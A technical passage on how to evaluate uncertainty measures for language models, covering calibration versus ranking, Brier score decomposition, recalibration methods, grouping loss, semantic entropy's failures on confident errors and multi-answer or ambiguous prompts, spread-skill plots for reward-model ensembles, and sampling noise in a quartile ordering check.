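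Real uncertainty measures can also order answers well while being poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. The negative log probability of the chosen answer was among the best measures by AUROC for 11 of the models, but for several, including the MedGemma family, it was also among the worst calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini had a competitive AUROC, but its ECE was above 39 percentage points with every method.

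*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its uncertainty. One version earned rewards for matching whether its answers were right, and the other for matching entropy scores that the researchers had already converted to probabilities. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the two ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 66.9% and 66.7%. But the first version had an ECE of 33.3 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the second.

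### Calibration without any order

Calibrated estimates can also fail to order prompts correctly. Berta and colleagues imagine a city where it rains every other day. A forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. In the example above, overall accuracy is 65%, so a model that always stated a confidence of 0.65 would have an ECE of 0. Its confidence could not be used to rank the prompts, so any division into quartiles would be arbitrary.

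By the exact definition, a constant confidence has an RCE of 0, because all prompts tie on both uncertainty and expected quality. The binned estimate, as noted earlier, would be close to 1/2. An RCE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many distinct values the uncertainty measure takes.

### What the Brier score separates

The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, covers both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). If $P_k$ is the $k$-th stated probability, $n_k$ the number of responses that received it, $a_k$ their accuracy and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy, then

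$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the squared version of calibration error, so smaller is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, so larger is better. Outcome uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. The next table applies the formula to the four-group example and two alternatives.

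| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.1041 | 0.0125 | 0.2275 | 0.3191 |
| Always 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.2275 | 0.2150 |

The perfectly ordered measure has a worse Brier score than the constant one. Correcting its confidences to match the accuracies, as in the last row, removes the reliability term and gives it the best score of the three by a small margin. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the terms are differences between scores like these. Reliability is how much the correction improves the score (0.3191 − 0.2150), and resolution is how much better the corrected forecast scores than the constant one (0.2275 − 0.2150).

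The quartile check uses only the four accuracies. These are enough to calculate resolution, but reliability also requires the stated confidences. Resolution differs from what the check tests because it ignores direction. If the accuracies rose from 0.50 in Q1 to 0.80 in Q4, the resolution would still be 0.0125, but the check would fail. Accuracies of 0.651, 0.650, 0.650 and 0.649 would pass with a resolution of less than one millionth.

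When confidence varies continuously, the three terms no longer add up exactly, because binning replaces each forecast with its bin's average. Siegert recommends calculating the terms from the score differences instead, which keeps the sum exact.

### One rescaling away from calibration

For right-or-wrong answers, Huang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if an uncertainty measure has a rank-calibration error (RCE) of 0, exactly one strictly decreasing function turns it into a calibrated confidence. Conversely, any strictly decreasing function of a calibrated confidence is a rank-calibrated uncertainty measure.

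The proof is short. When answers are right or wrong, the quality curve reg(u) is the probability of a right answer at uncertainty $u$. Define a new confidence as $C = \text{reg}(U)$. Rank-calibration means that the curve falls strictly, so each value of $C$ comes from a single value of $U$, and knowing one is the same as knowing the other. Therefore

$$P(A = 1 \mid C = \text{reg}(u)) = P(A = 1 \mid U = u) = \text{reg}(u),$$

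which is the definition of calibration. No other strictly decreasing function $g$ would work, because the success rate at $g(u)$ is also reg(u), and calibration requires the two to be equal. For the converse, suppose $C$ is calibrated. A response with a higher $h(C)$, where $h$ is strictly decreasing, has a lower $C$ and so a lower success rate.

In the four-group example, let the uncertainty $u$ be 1 minus the stated confidence, which gives 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. The function $0.85 - 5u$ turns these into 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but finding it requires graded responses.

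The link applies only when the RCE is exactly 0. Huang and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that for any two numbers above 0 and up to 1/2, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE. For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its confidence is drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.6. The confidence carries no information, so the accuracy curve is flat and the RCE is 1/2. The ECE is 0.1, the average distance between the confidence and 0.6. Their proof gets lower RCEs by allowing ties. If the same model states 0.45 half the time and 0.55 the other half, the ECE is still 0.1 but the RCE falls to 0.25.

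The proposition establishes that, in general, one cannot infer either error from the other. But because all the measures in its proof are uninformative, it doesn't show how the two errors are related among the measures people use. It also shows that an uninformative measure can get a lower RCE by taking fewer distinct values.

The theorem assumes that the true success rate falls with every increase in uncertainty. Passing the quartile check is a much weaker condition, because the check compares only four averages from a finite sample and allows two of them to be equal. In the earlier example, the measure passed even though the most uncertain 5% of prompts had a quality of 0.80 and the rest of Q4 had 0.40. No decreasing function could make that measure calibrated, because the most uncertain 5% need a higher confidence than the rest of Q4.

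The four quartile averages provide a crude calibrated confidence. If the true accuracy in Q3 is 60%, then assigning a confidence of 0.60 to every prompt in Q3 is calibrated by construction. This works whatever order the quartiles fall in, so passing the ordering check shows only one additional thing, that the new confidence never rises as the original uncertainty rises.

### Recalibration

Histogram binning is the general form of this correction. The researcher randomly splits the graded responses in two, sorts the first part into bins by uncertainty, and records each bin's mean quality. Each response in the second part then receives the recorded mean for its bin as its new confidence. The researcher keeps the second part separate to test whether the correction works on responses that weren't used to fit it.

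Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It starts with each graded response in its own block, ordered from most to least certain. Whenever a less certain block has a higher average grade than the more certain block beside it, the two merge. This continues until the averages fall from block to block, and each block's average becomes the new confidence for its members. Platt scaling, a third method, fits only two parameters, $A$ and $B$, in the S-shaped curve $p = \sigma(As + B)$, where $s$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

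Huang and colleagues write that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can improve rank-calibration, because both are monotone. This is right for Platt scaling, whose strictly monotone curve keeps every pair of responses in the same order if it runs in the expected direction. For the same reason, strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, as *proxymate* (2026) proves. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but it can create ties, as Berta and colleagues point out, and ties can change both rank-calibration and AUROC.

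The earlier example of four bins with mean qualities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.55 shows the difference. Histogram binning gives Q3 a confidence of 0.74 and Q2 a confidence of 0.70, so Q3 moves ahead of Q2 and the estimated RCE on those data falls from 1/6 to 0. Isotonic regression gives both groups 0.72, which lowers the estimated RCE to 1/12, but only because the measure no longer distinguishes the two groups. Of the three methods, only histogram binning can correct a wrong order by reversing it. *CalArena* (2026) describes a variant of isotonic regression that avoids ties by drawing straight lines between the centres of the blocks.

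Huang and colleagues applied histogram binning to semantic entropy for GPT-3.5-turbo, using half of each dataset for fitting and the other half for testing. The table shows the RCE before and after binning for two quality scores.

| Dataset | Rouge-L before | Rouge-L after | METEOR before | METEOR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles | 0.113 | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.066 |
| Natural Questions | 0.052 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
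| SQuAD | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.086 | 0.046 |
| TriviaQA | 0.059 | 0.026 | 0.209 | 0.047 |

The RCE fell in all 24 comparisons across their datasets, quality scores and temperatures, by 42% to 80%. The reversals in semantic entropy were therefore mostly systematic. If they had come from sampling error, an order learned from one half of the data would not have worked better on the other half. The "before" figures also match those for the full datasets. Smaller samples tend to raise the RCE, so the table probably understates the improvement. Huang and colleagues caution that each correction applies to a specific benchmark.

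Isotonic regression also has a calibration guarantee. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, prove that with $n$ graded right-or-wrong answers, its ECE on new data shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$, whatever the relationship between score and accuracy. The proof works because the method produces few distinct values, so most of them are based on many answers. By their formula, 1,000 answers can produce at most 89 values. But the guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the bound takes more than 64 times as much data.

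No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling, because it gives every distinct score its own probability. Platt scaling can still work better in practice. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the confidence that readers infer from phrases such as "probably" and found that Platt scaling consistently outperformed isotonic regression and histogram binning. Berta and colleagues note that restricting the shape of the curve limits overfitting, which matters most when graded answers are scarce.

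Recalibration can't make an uninformative measure informative. In material on verifying weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert explain that forecasters can always correct reliability statistically but can't improve resolution this way. In the four-group example, resolution is 0.0125 before and after the correction. Getting a larger gap between good and bad responses requires a different measure.

### What calibration can still hide

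Even a perfectly calibrated confidence can be wrong for every prompt. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.5 for a group of prompts and gets half of them right. It might have a 50% chance on each prompt, or a 20% chance on half of them and an 80% chance on the others. The group's average is 0.5 either way, so its quartile mean and ECE would be the same. Grouping loss is the error from giving the same confidence to prompts with different chances of success, and *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) developed a way to estimate it.

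*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel et al., 2024) splits the expected Brier score into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss, which comes from the randomness of each answer. In the mixed group, the calibration loss is 0. The grouping loss is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, because each prompt's true probability is 0.2 or 0.8, which is 0.3 away from the stated 0.5. The irreducible loss is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, for a total of 0.25. If every prompt had a 50% chance, the total would be the same, but all of it would be irreducible.

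To look for grouping loss in language models, Chen and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by how consistent its answers were. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. A user who asked mainly about Indian or Chinese people would have been badly misled by a confidence score that looked accurate on average.

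Their remedy, recalibrating each subgroup separately, improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss. The subgroups can come from known features, such as nationality, or from a decision tree that searches the model's internal representations of the questions for groups with different error rates. Neither method is certain to find every difference, and a search that finds none may have tried the wrong subgroups. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that researchers can put a lower bound on grouping loss but struggle to put an upper bound on it.

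Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty with language models because they can run the same prompt repeatedly, whereas a weather forecaster sees each day only once. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) calibrates against each prompt's success rate instead of the correctness of one response. Two independently sampled and graded responses per prompt are enough to estimate how much the success rates vary within a group. If every prompt in the group had a 50% chance of a correct response, both responses would be right 25% of the time. If half the prompts have a 20% chance and half have an 80% chance, both are right $(0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 34\%$ of the time, and the difference of 0.09 is the grouping loss. This measures the loss for the group as a whole, but two responses per prompt are too few to tell which prompts have which chance.

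## What an uncertainty measure should predict

The quartile check assumes that uncertain prompts should get worse responses on average, but many uncertainty measures predict something else, such as how much response quality varies. Suppose a model answers one prompt many times and someone grades every response. The grades have a mean, $m$, and a standard deviation, $s$, which is the typical distance of a grade from the mean. Two requests for a short poem might both have $s = 1$ on a ten-point scale, while one has $m = 9$ and the other $m = 3$. A measure that gives both prompts the same uncertainty matches the spread of the grades, but it can't be used to find the bad poems.

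If a measure estimates $s$, the quartile averages depend on how $m$ and $s$ are related in the prompts the researcher collected. The measure passes if prompts with more variable responses also tend to have worse ones, because average quality then falls from the lowest to the highest uncertainty quartile. If $m$ and $s$ are unrelated, the averages differ only by noise, no matter how accurately the measure estimates $s$.

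Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, $q^2 \le q$, so the variance $s^2$ can't exceed $m(1-m)$. A large spread is therefore possible only for prompts of middling quality, and $s = 0.5$ requires $m = 0.5$. A small spread is possible at any level of quality, so the result of the check depends mostly on whether the prompts with a small spread have good or bad responses.

### One accurate measure, opposite results

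Suppose a model gives the right answer to a prompt with probability $p$, and all its wrong responses agree on one wrong answer. The semantic entropy in bits (using logarithms to base 2) is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged, so a prompt the model gets right 95% of the time has the same entropy as one it gets right 5% of the time. The table shows success rates at four levels of entropy for easy prompts, hard prompts and two mixtures.

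| Entropy (bits) | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Half easy, half hard | 80% easy, 20% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 77% |
| 0.61 | 85% | 15% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.88 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 62% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The entropies are exactly right in every column. The measure easily passes the test when all the prompts are easy, and it also passes when 80% of them are. On the hard prompts, quality rises with uncertainty, and in the even mixture the two are unrelated. Moving from an old benchmark to a much harder one could therefore reverse the result without any change in how well the measure works.

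The reversal happens because the wrong responses agree with each other. If they were spread evenly over ten different wrong answers, the entropy at success rate $p$ would be $H(p) + (1-p)\log_2 10$. That is 0.45 bits at 95% success, 1.11 at 85%, 1.88 at 70%, 2.66 at 50%, 3.21 at 30%, 3.43 at 15% and 3.44 at 5%. Entropy now rises whenever quality drops, so the measure passes the test on both easy and hard prompts. Entropy is therefore a good guide to quality when a model's errors are spread over many different answers.

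### Lack of knowledge and the question itself

Responses can also vary when none of them is wrong. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical questions. A model should always answer insulin when asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, so any variation reflects a lack of knowledge. But it could reasonably name metformin, sulfonylureas or several other drugs when asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty from the question itself *aleatoric*. Better training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but the question about type 2 diabetes will still have several reasonable answers.

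The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty isn't fixed. *Creating and evaluating uncertainty estimates with neural networks for environmental-science applications* (Haynes, Lagerquist et al., 2023) points out that mathematicians and machine-learning researchers draw it in different places, and that adding information to a dataset can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. For example, adding the patient's other illnesses to a prompt might leave only one suitable drug. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) also notes that epistemic uncertainty isn't a property of the data, so there is no true value to test estimates of it against.

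Tomov and colleagues avoid that difficulty by assuming that each question has a true distribution over answers, $p^*$. If $p$ is the model's distribution, then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{\text{from the question}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{from lack of knowledge}}.$$

When only one answer is right, the term from the question is 0, and the term from lack of knowledge is the negative log of the probability that the model gives the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for such questions, high entropy guarantees a substantial lack of knowledge. A model with high entropy can't give a large probability to any answer, including the right one. With eleven possible answers, for example, an entropy of 2.66 bits means that no answer has a probability above about 50%.

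Low entropy comes with a weaker guarantee, because the model may be sure of a wrong answer. It is reassuring only if the model is seldom confidently wrong, and the average negative log probability of the right answer limits how often that can happen. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.95 on 60% of the prompts. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, so its negative log probability is at least 3.0 (using natural logarithms). If the average over all prompts is 0.3, at most $0.3/(0.6 \times 3.0)$, or 17%, of these confident answers can be wrong. If the average is 1.0, the limit rises to 56%.

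### Confident errors

Models confidently give wrong answers to many of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC for semantic entropy on this set of 0.58 with Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models, where 0.5 is chance. Asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets but no more than 0.64 on TruthfulQA.

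The model's internal activations still contained useful information, since a simple classifier that Cho and colleagues trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.94 on TruthfulQA. But the classifier needed labelled right and wrong answers, and classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA did much worse on other question sets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. The experiments also used answers supplied by the dataset. This may put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because it is measured per question and can't distinguish between two answers to the same question.

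Semantic entropy does no better on responses that a model writes itself. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.51 on 200 TruthfulQA questions and attributes this to alignment training, which uses human preferences to make models more helpful. In a larger test, Liu drew ten responses from an aligned model to each of 790 questions. For 40% of the questions, all ten responses fell into a single group of similar answers. Semantic entropy is then 0 whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. Average token entropy did slightly better on them, with an AUROC of 0.60.

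Liu compared Qwen3-14B before and after this training and found that the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose from 1.0% to 28.5%. The size of the effect depends on the model and the training method. The share was 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, an open model trained with a different recipe. The share also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. In the larger test, grouping by wording gave the 40% figure, and grouping by meaning gave 79%.

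When this many prompts tie at an entropy of 0, some confident errors will land in Q1 and lower its average. The check can still pass if the model is confidently right much more often than it is confidently wrong.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the most common measures have a basic limit, because they assess how consistent a model's responses are with each other and not whether they are right. They also found that measures disagree about which prompts are uncertain. On a set of science questions, they compared the tenth of prompts that were most uncertain by semantic entropy with the tenth that were most uncertain by the model's own judgement of its answers. The two lists shared only about 15% of their prompts, when chance alone would give 10%.

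### Comparing several models

One proposed remedy is to compare a model's responses with those of other models. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) calculate two quantities from sampled responses. The first is the usual variation within a model, 1 minus the average similarity among its own responses. The second, which they call total uncertainty, is 1 minus the average similarity between its responses and those of other models. The disagreement between models is the total uncertainty minus the within-model variation.

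Suppose similarity is 1 for responses with the same meaning and 0 for all others. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, its responses don't vary in meaning. If every other model answers Canberra, the first model's total uncertainty is 1, all of it from disagreement with the other models. In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that choosing models from different companies is the simplest way to get a useful comparison set.

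Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Both approaches used ten responses, either all from one model or two from each of the five. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than within-model variation on every task, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. Disagreement between models also detected confident errors. Among the 5% of responses with the least within-model variation, it was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

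Disagreement works best when added to within-model variation. On seven of the ten tasks, disagreement alone was worse than within-model variation at identifying which answers to withhold, but their sum, total uncertainty, was better than either on all ten. The gains for larger models were uneven. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both.

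The method can't detect an error that all the models share. The improvement on TruthfulQA was small, which Hamidieh and colleagues attribute to questions with several valid or differently phrased answers. Shared misconceptions could be another reason, since the models probably learned from much of the same text. Disagreement can also be high when every model is right. If one model always names a camel when asked for a desert animal and another always names a scorpion, they disagree completely even though both answers are correct.

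### Prompts with many good answers

$N$ equally likely answers give an entropy of $\log_2 N$ bits, so if a single model names eight desert animals equally often, its semantic entropy is 3 bits, three times the highest value in the table of easy and hard prompts. The prompt would probably end up in Q4 even though every response is right.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this on 539 groups of matched questions. Each group contains a question with one right answer, a question with several, and a question that is too vague to answer. A typical question with several right answers asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Five models were about as accurate on the questions with several answers as on those with one, but their correct answers to the questions with several answers had higher uncertainty on all 16 measures tested.

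The measures also ranked responses by quality less accurately on questions with several answers than on questions with one. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one, the average score of semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The score for confidence that the models stated in words fell from 0.61 to 0.26. However, 7 of the 16 measures did slightly better on questions with several answers for one Qwen model, as did 4 for one Llama model. Scores also fell in a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which covered only measures that don't need token probabilities.

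Tomov and colleagues found an even larger drop, though they were predicting lack of knowledge rather than response quality. For two sets of questions with several answers, they estimated the true distribution $p^*$ from how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. They then checked how often a measure correctly ranked two questions by lack of knowledge, as defined in their formula. Semantic entropy ranked them correctly 73% to 91% of the time on ordinary trivia questions, but only 52% to 59% on one of the new sets and 57% to 67% on the other. For questions with the widest range of answers, the ranking tended to be reversed.

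This definition is stricter than most users would want. It requires a model asked to name a princess in *Frozen* to answer Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%, because that is how often the two names appear. A model that always answers Elsa would have a large error, although every answer is right. The experiment is good evidence that entropy doesn't indicate how closely a model matches $p^*$, but *Why Don't You Know?* is more relevant to the quartile check because it grades the responses.

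Variety can be part of quality. Someone who asks for story ideas several times will want different ones, while someone who repeats a factual question will not. In *Generation space size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) wrote 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt allows a wider range of good responses, such as "Write an email" and "Write an email to Dan". Semantic entropy was higher for the broader prompt only 48% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Two versions of a measure that compares numerical representations of the responses did best, and ranked the prompts correctly 59% to 75% of the time. Yu and colleagues assume that a model's responses vary more when the prompt allows more variety. Low accuracy could therefore mean that the measure is poor or that the model writes much the same thing whatever the prompt allows.

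Prompts with many good answers add successes to the high-uncertainty quartiles, and vague prompts cause the opposite problem. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. The judge model marked all of these answers as wrong, even if the guess happened to be correct, because the prompt gave no basis for choosing it. With this grading, vague prompts add failures to the low-uncertainty quartiles.

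In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that errors became much more common as semantic entropy rose on clear questions, but that the error rate on ambiguous questions was similar at low and high entropy. When results for both kinds are pooled, quality could therefore fall steeply as uncertainty rises even if it barely changes on the ambiguous questions. Standard benchmarks contain both kinds, and about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous.

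Staliūnaitė and colleagues improved error prediction by training separate predictors for clear and ambiguous questions. This requires telling the two apart, which semantic entropy does poorly. For a Llama model on questions drawn from Natural Questions, semantic entropy identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.73 for the model's internal activations. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes a more direct approach of writing several clarified versions of the prompt and checking whether the model's answers differ between them. Large differences suggest that the original prompt was unclear.

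### Why expected quality can be the right target

A doctor who reviews the least certain tenth of a chatbot's draft replies wants to find the bad ones, whether they are bad because the model lacks medical knowledge or because the patient's question was vague. For this kind of triage, the uncertainty measure should predict expected quality, and the quartile check tests whether it does. A measure could estimate the spread perfectly and still fill the doctor's queue with good replies, in which case it should fail the check.

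Decision theory supports this view. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends choosing the action with the lowest expected loss given one's beliefs. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) defines total uncertainty as the loss a predictor expects from its own best prediction. The aleatoric part is the loss that would remain if the predictor knew the true probabilities, and the epistemic part is the rest. If quality is the opposite of loss, higher uncertainty means lower expected quality by definition.

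But the expected loss depends on the model's beliefs, which may be wrong. If a model is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its expected loss is zero. The definition also depends on how one measures loss, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) works through several options. With logarithmic loss, a model that names eight desert animals equally often has an uncertainty of 3 bits. If a guess counts only as right or wrong, the uncertainty is 7/8, the chance of guessing the next animal incorrectly. Both values correctly describe how hard the next response is to predict, but the user only needs a good response, and a grader who accepts any desert animal would record a loss of 0.

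How to act on uncertainty depends on its cause. *Why Don't You Know?* recommends declining to answer or looking up documents when the model lacks knowledge, and asking the user to clarify when the prompt is vague. If there are several good answers, the model can give one of them. A measure that passes the quartile check may help the doctor choose which replies to read, but a chatbot can't use it to choose among these actions.

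### Testing predictions of spread

Weather forecasters have a test for measures that predict the size of errors. They often produce a set of forecasts for the same event, called an ensemble, and use the spread of the forecasts to predict how far their average will be from the truth. The spread–skill plot, which Haynes and colleagues explain in detail, compares the predicted spread with the actual error. The researcher sorts the cases into bins by spread and calculates two numbers for each bin $k$:

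$$\text{SD}_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i} s_i, \qquad \text{RMSE}_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i}(y_i - \bar f_i)^2}.$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of cases in the bin, $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts for case $i$, $\bar f_i$ is their average, and $y_i$ is the observed outcome. The plot has $\text{SD}_k$ on the horizontal axis and $\text{RMSE}_k$, the root mean squared error, on the vertical axis. If a point is on the diagonal, the spread correctly predicts the error. If it is above the diagonal, the errors are larger than predicted and the ensemble is overconfident. If it is below, the ensemble is underconfident.

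The average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, summarises the spread–skill plot much as the ECE summarises a reliability diagram. Haynes and colleagues write that the plot tests only calibration, and that the discard test, which removes the most uncertain cases first, tests only ranking. Their claim about the plot is true of an ensemble whose spread is always the same. But if the bins have different spreads and all the points lie on the diagonal, the bins must also be in the right order by error.

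An uncertainty measure may predict how much the grades for a prompt's responses vary without predicting their average. A researcher can test such a measure by grading several responses to each prompt and comparing the predicted standard deviation with the observed one. In the entropy example, right-or-wrong grades have $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the entropies imply standard deviations of 0.22, 0.36, 0.46 and 0.50. These are correct for both the easy and hard prompts, so the measure passes this test on both sets.

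The spread–skill plot is well suited to ensembles of reward models. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score how good a response is. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating how uncertain such a score is. One common method trains several small scoring networks on top of the same language model, then uses the average of their outputs as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. A high standard deviation means the score could be much too high or much too low. The networks' outputs might vary as much for an unusual but excellent response as for a terrible one.

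Suppose the scores are on a ten-point scale, and 1,000 responses with accurate human ratings are sorted into quarters by the ensemble's standard deviation.

| Group | Mean spread | Actual error (RMSE) | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Q2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Q3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Q4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.2 |

The quartile check fails because the most uncertain responses have the highest average rating. The spread–skill plot shows that the measure is useful, because the errors grow with the spread. The errors are always twice as large as predicted, so doubling the spreads would put all four points on the diagonal. This overconfidence is plausible when the scoring networks share a language model, because a mistake in the shared model can affect all of them without making them disagree.

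Most real reward models learn only from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The predicted probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so the rewards have no fixed zero point. The researcher must either convert them to the scale of the human ratings, using a separate set of responses, or apply the test to the predicted probabilities.

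Testing the probabilities requires several human judgements per pair. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response and every network in the ensemble predicts exactly 0.7. The spread and the error in the probability are both 0. But each person's choice is either 0 or 1, so the root mean squared error against individual choices is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} = 0.46$. The ensemble would look badly overconfident only because people disagree. If 20 people judge each pair, the researcher can compare the prediction with the share who chose the first response, correcting for the sampling error in that share.

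*RewardUQ* uses a different test. It converts each uncertainty into a lower and an upper bound on the preference probability, groups the bounds into bins, and records an error when the observed share of preferences in a bin falls below the average lower bound or above the average upper bound. The test doesn't penalize bounds that are too wide, so a model whose lower bounds were all close to 0 and upper bounds all close to 1 would get a nearly perfect result. A spread–skill plot would reveal this problem, because an ensemble with spreads that were much too large would have points far below the diagonal.

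## Sampling noise and tests for a trend

Each quartile mean comes from a limited number of prompts, so the four means can fall in the right order by chance even when the uncertainty measure is useless, or in the wrong order even when it is good.

### Passing by chance

If a measure carries no information about quality, sorting prompts by it is the same as shuffling them. The four quartile means can then come in $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ equally likely orders, and in only one of them does mean quality fall from each quartile to the next. A useless measure therefore passes the quartile check 1 time in 24, or 4.2% of the time. The chance is 1 in 6 with three groups and 1 in 120 with five.

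Equal quartile means also count as a pass, so a useless uncertainty measure is slightly more likely to pass when answers are graded right or wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, a useless measure passes about 6% of the time with 100 prompts per quartile and about 8% with 25.

The risk grows with the number of measures. Among ten independent useless measures, the chance that at least one passes is

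$$1 - \left(\tfrac{23}{24}\right)^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

If all 46 measures that Agnimo and colleagues compared were useless, about two would pass by chance on average. A researcher who decides which end of the scale is good after seeing the means doubles each measure's chance of passing, from 1 in 24 to 1 in 12.

The order of the means is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself, since chance could easily produce a perfect order with tiny gaps. The size of the differences matters more. In the Qwen-4B results described earlier, the most and least certain quarters differed in accuracy by 31.4 percentage points, or about ten standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain.

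### Failing by chance

Suppose that quality really does fall by 0.03 from each quartile to the next, that the quality scores within a quartile have a standard deviation of 0.25, and that each quartile contains 100 prompts. The standard error of one quartile mean is

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.025,$$

and the standard error of the difference between two means is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.025 = 0.035$. Each true step is smaller than its own standard error. Any given pair of neighbours comes out in the right order about 80% of the time, but all four means do so only about 46% of the time. This good measure fails the check more often than it passes.

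Comparing only Q1 with Q4 works better because the true difference between them is 0.09, or 2.5 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects it about 72% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes.

| Prompts per quartile | Standard error of a difference | Chance of a perfect order | Chance of detecting Q1 against Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.071 | 20% | 25% |
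| 50 | 0.050 | 30% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.035 | 46% | 72% |
| 200 | 0.025 | 67% | 95% |
| 400 | 0.018 | 87% | over 99% |

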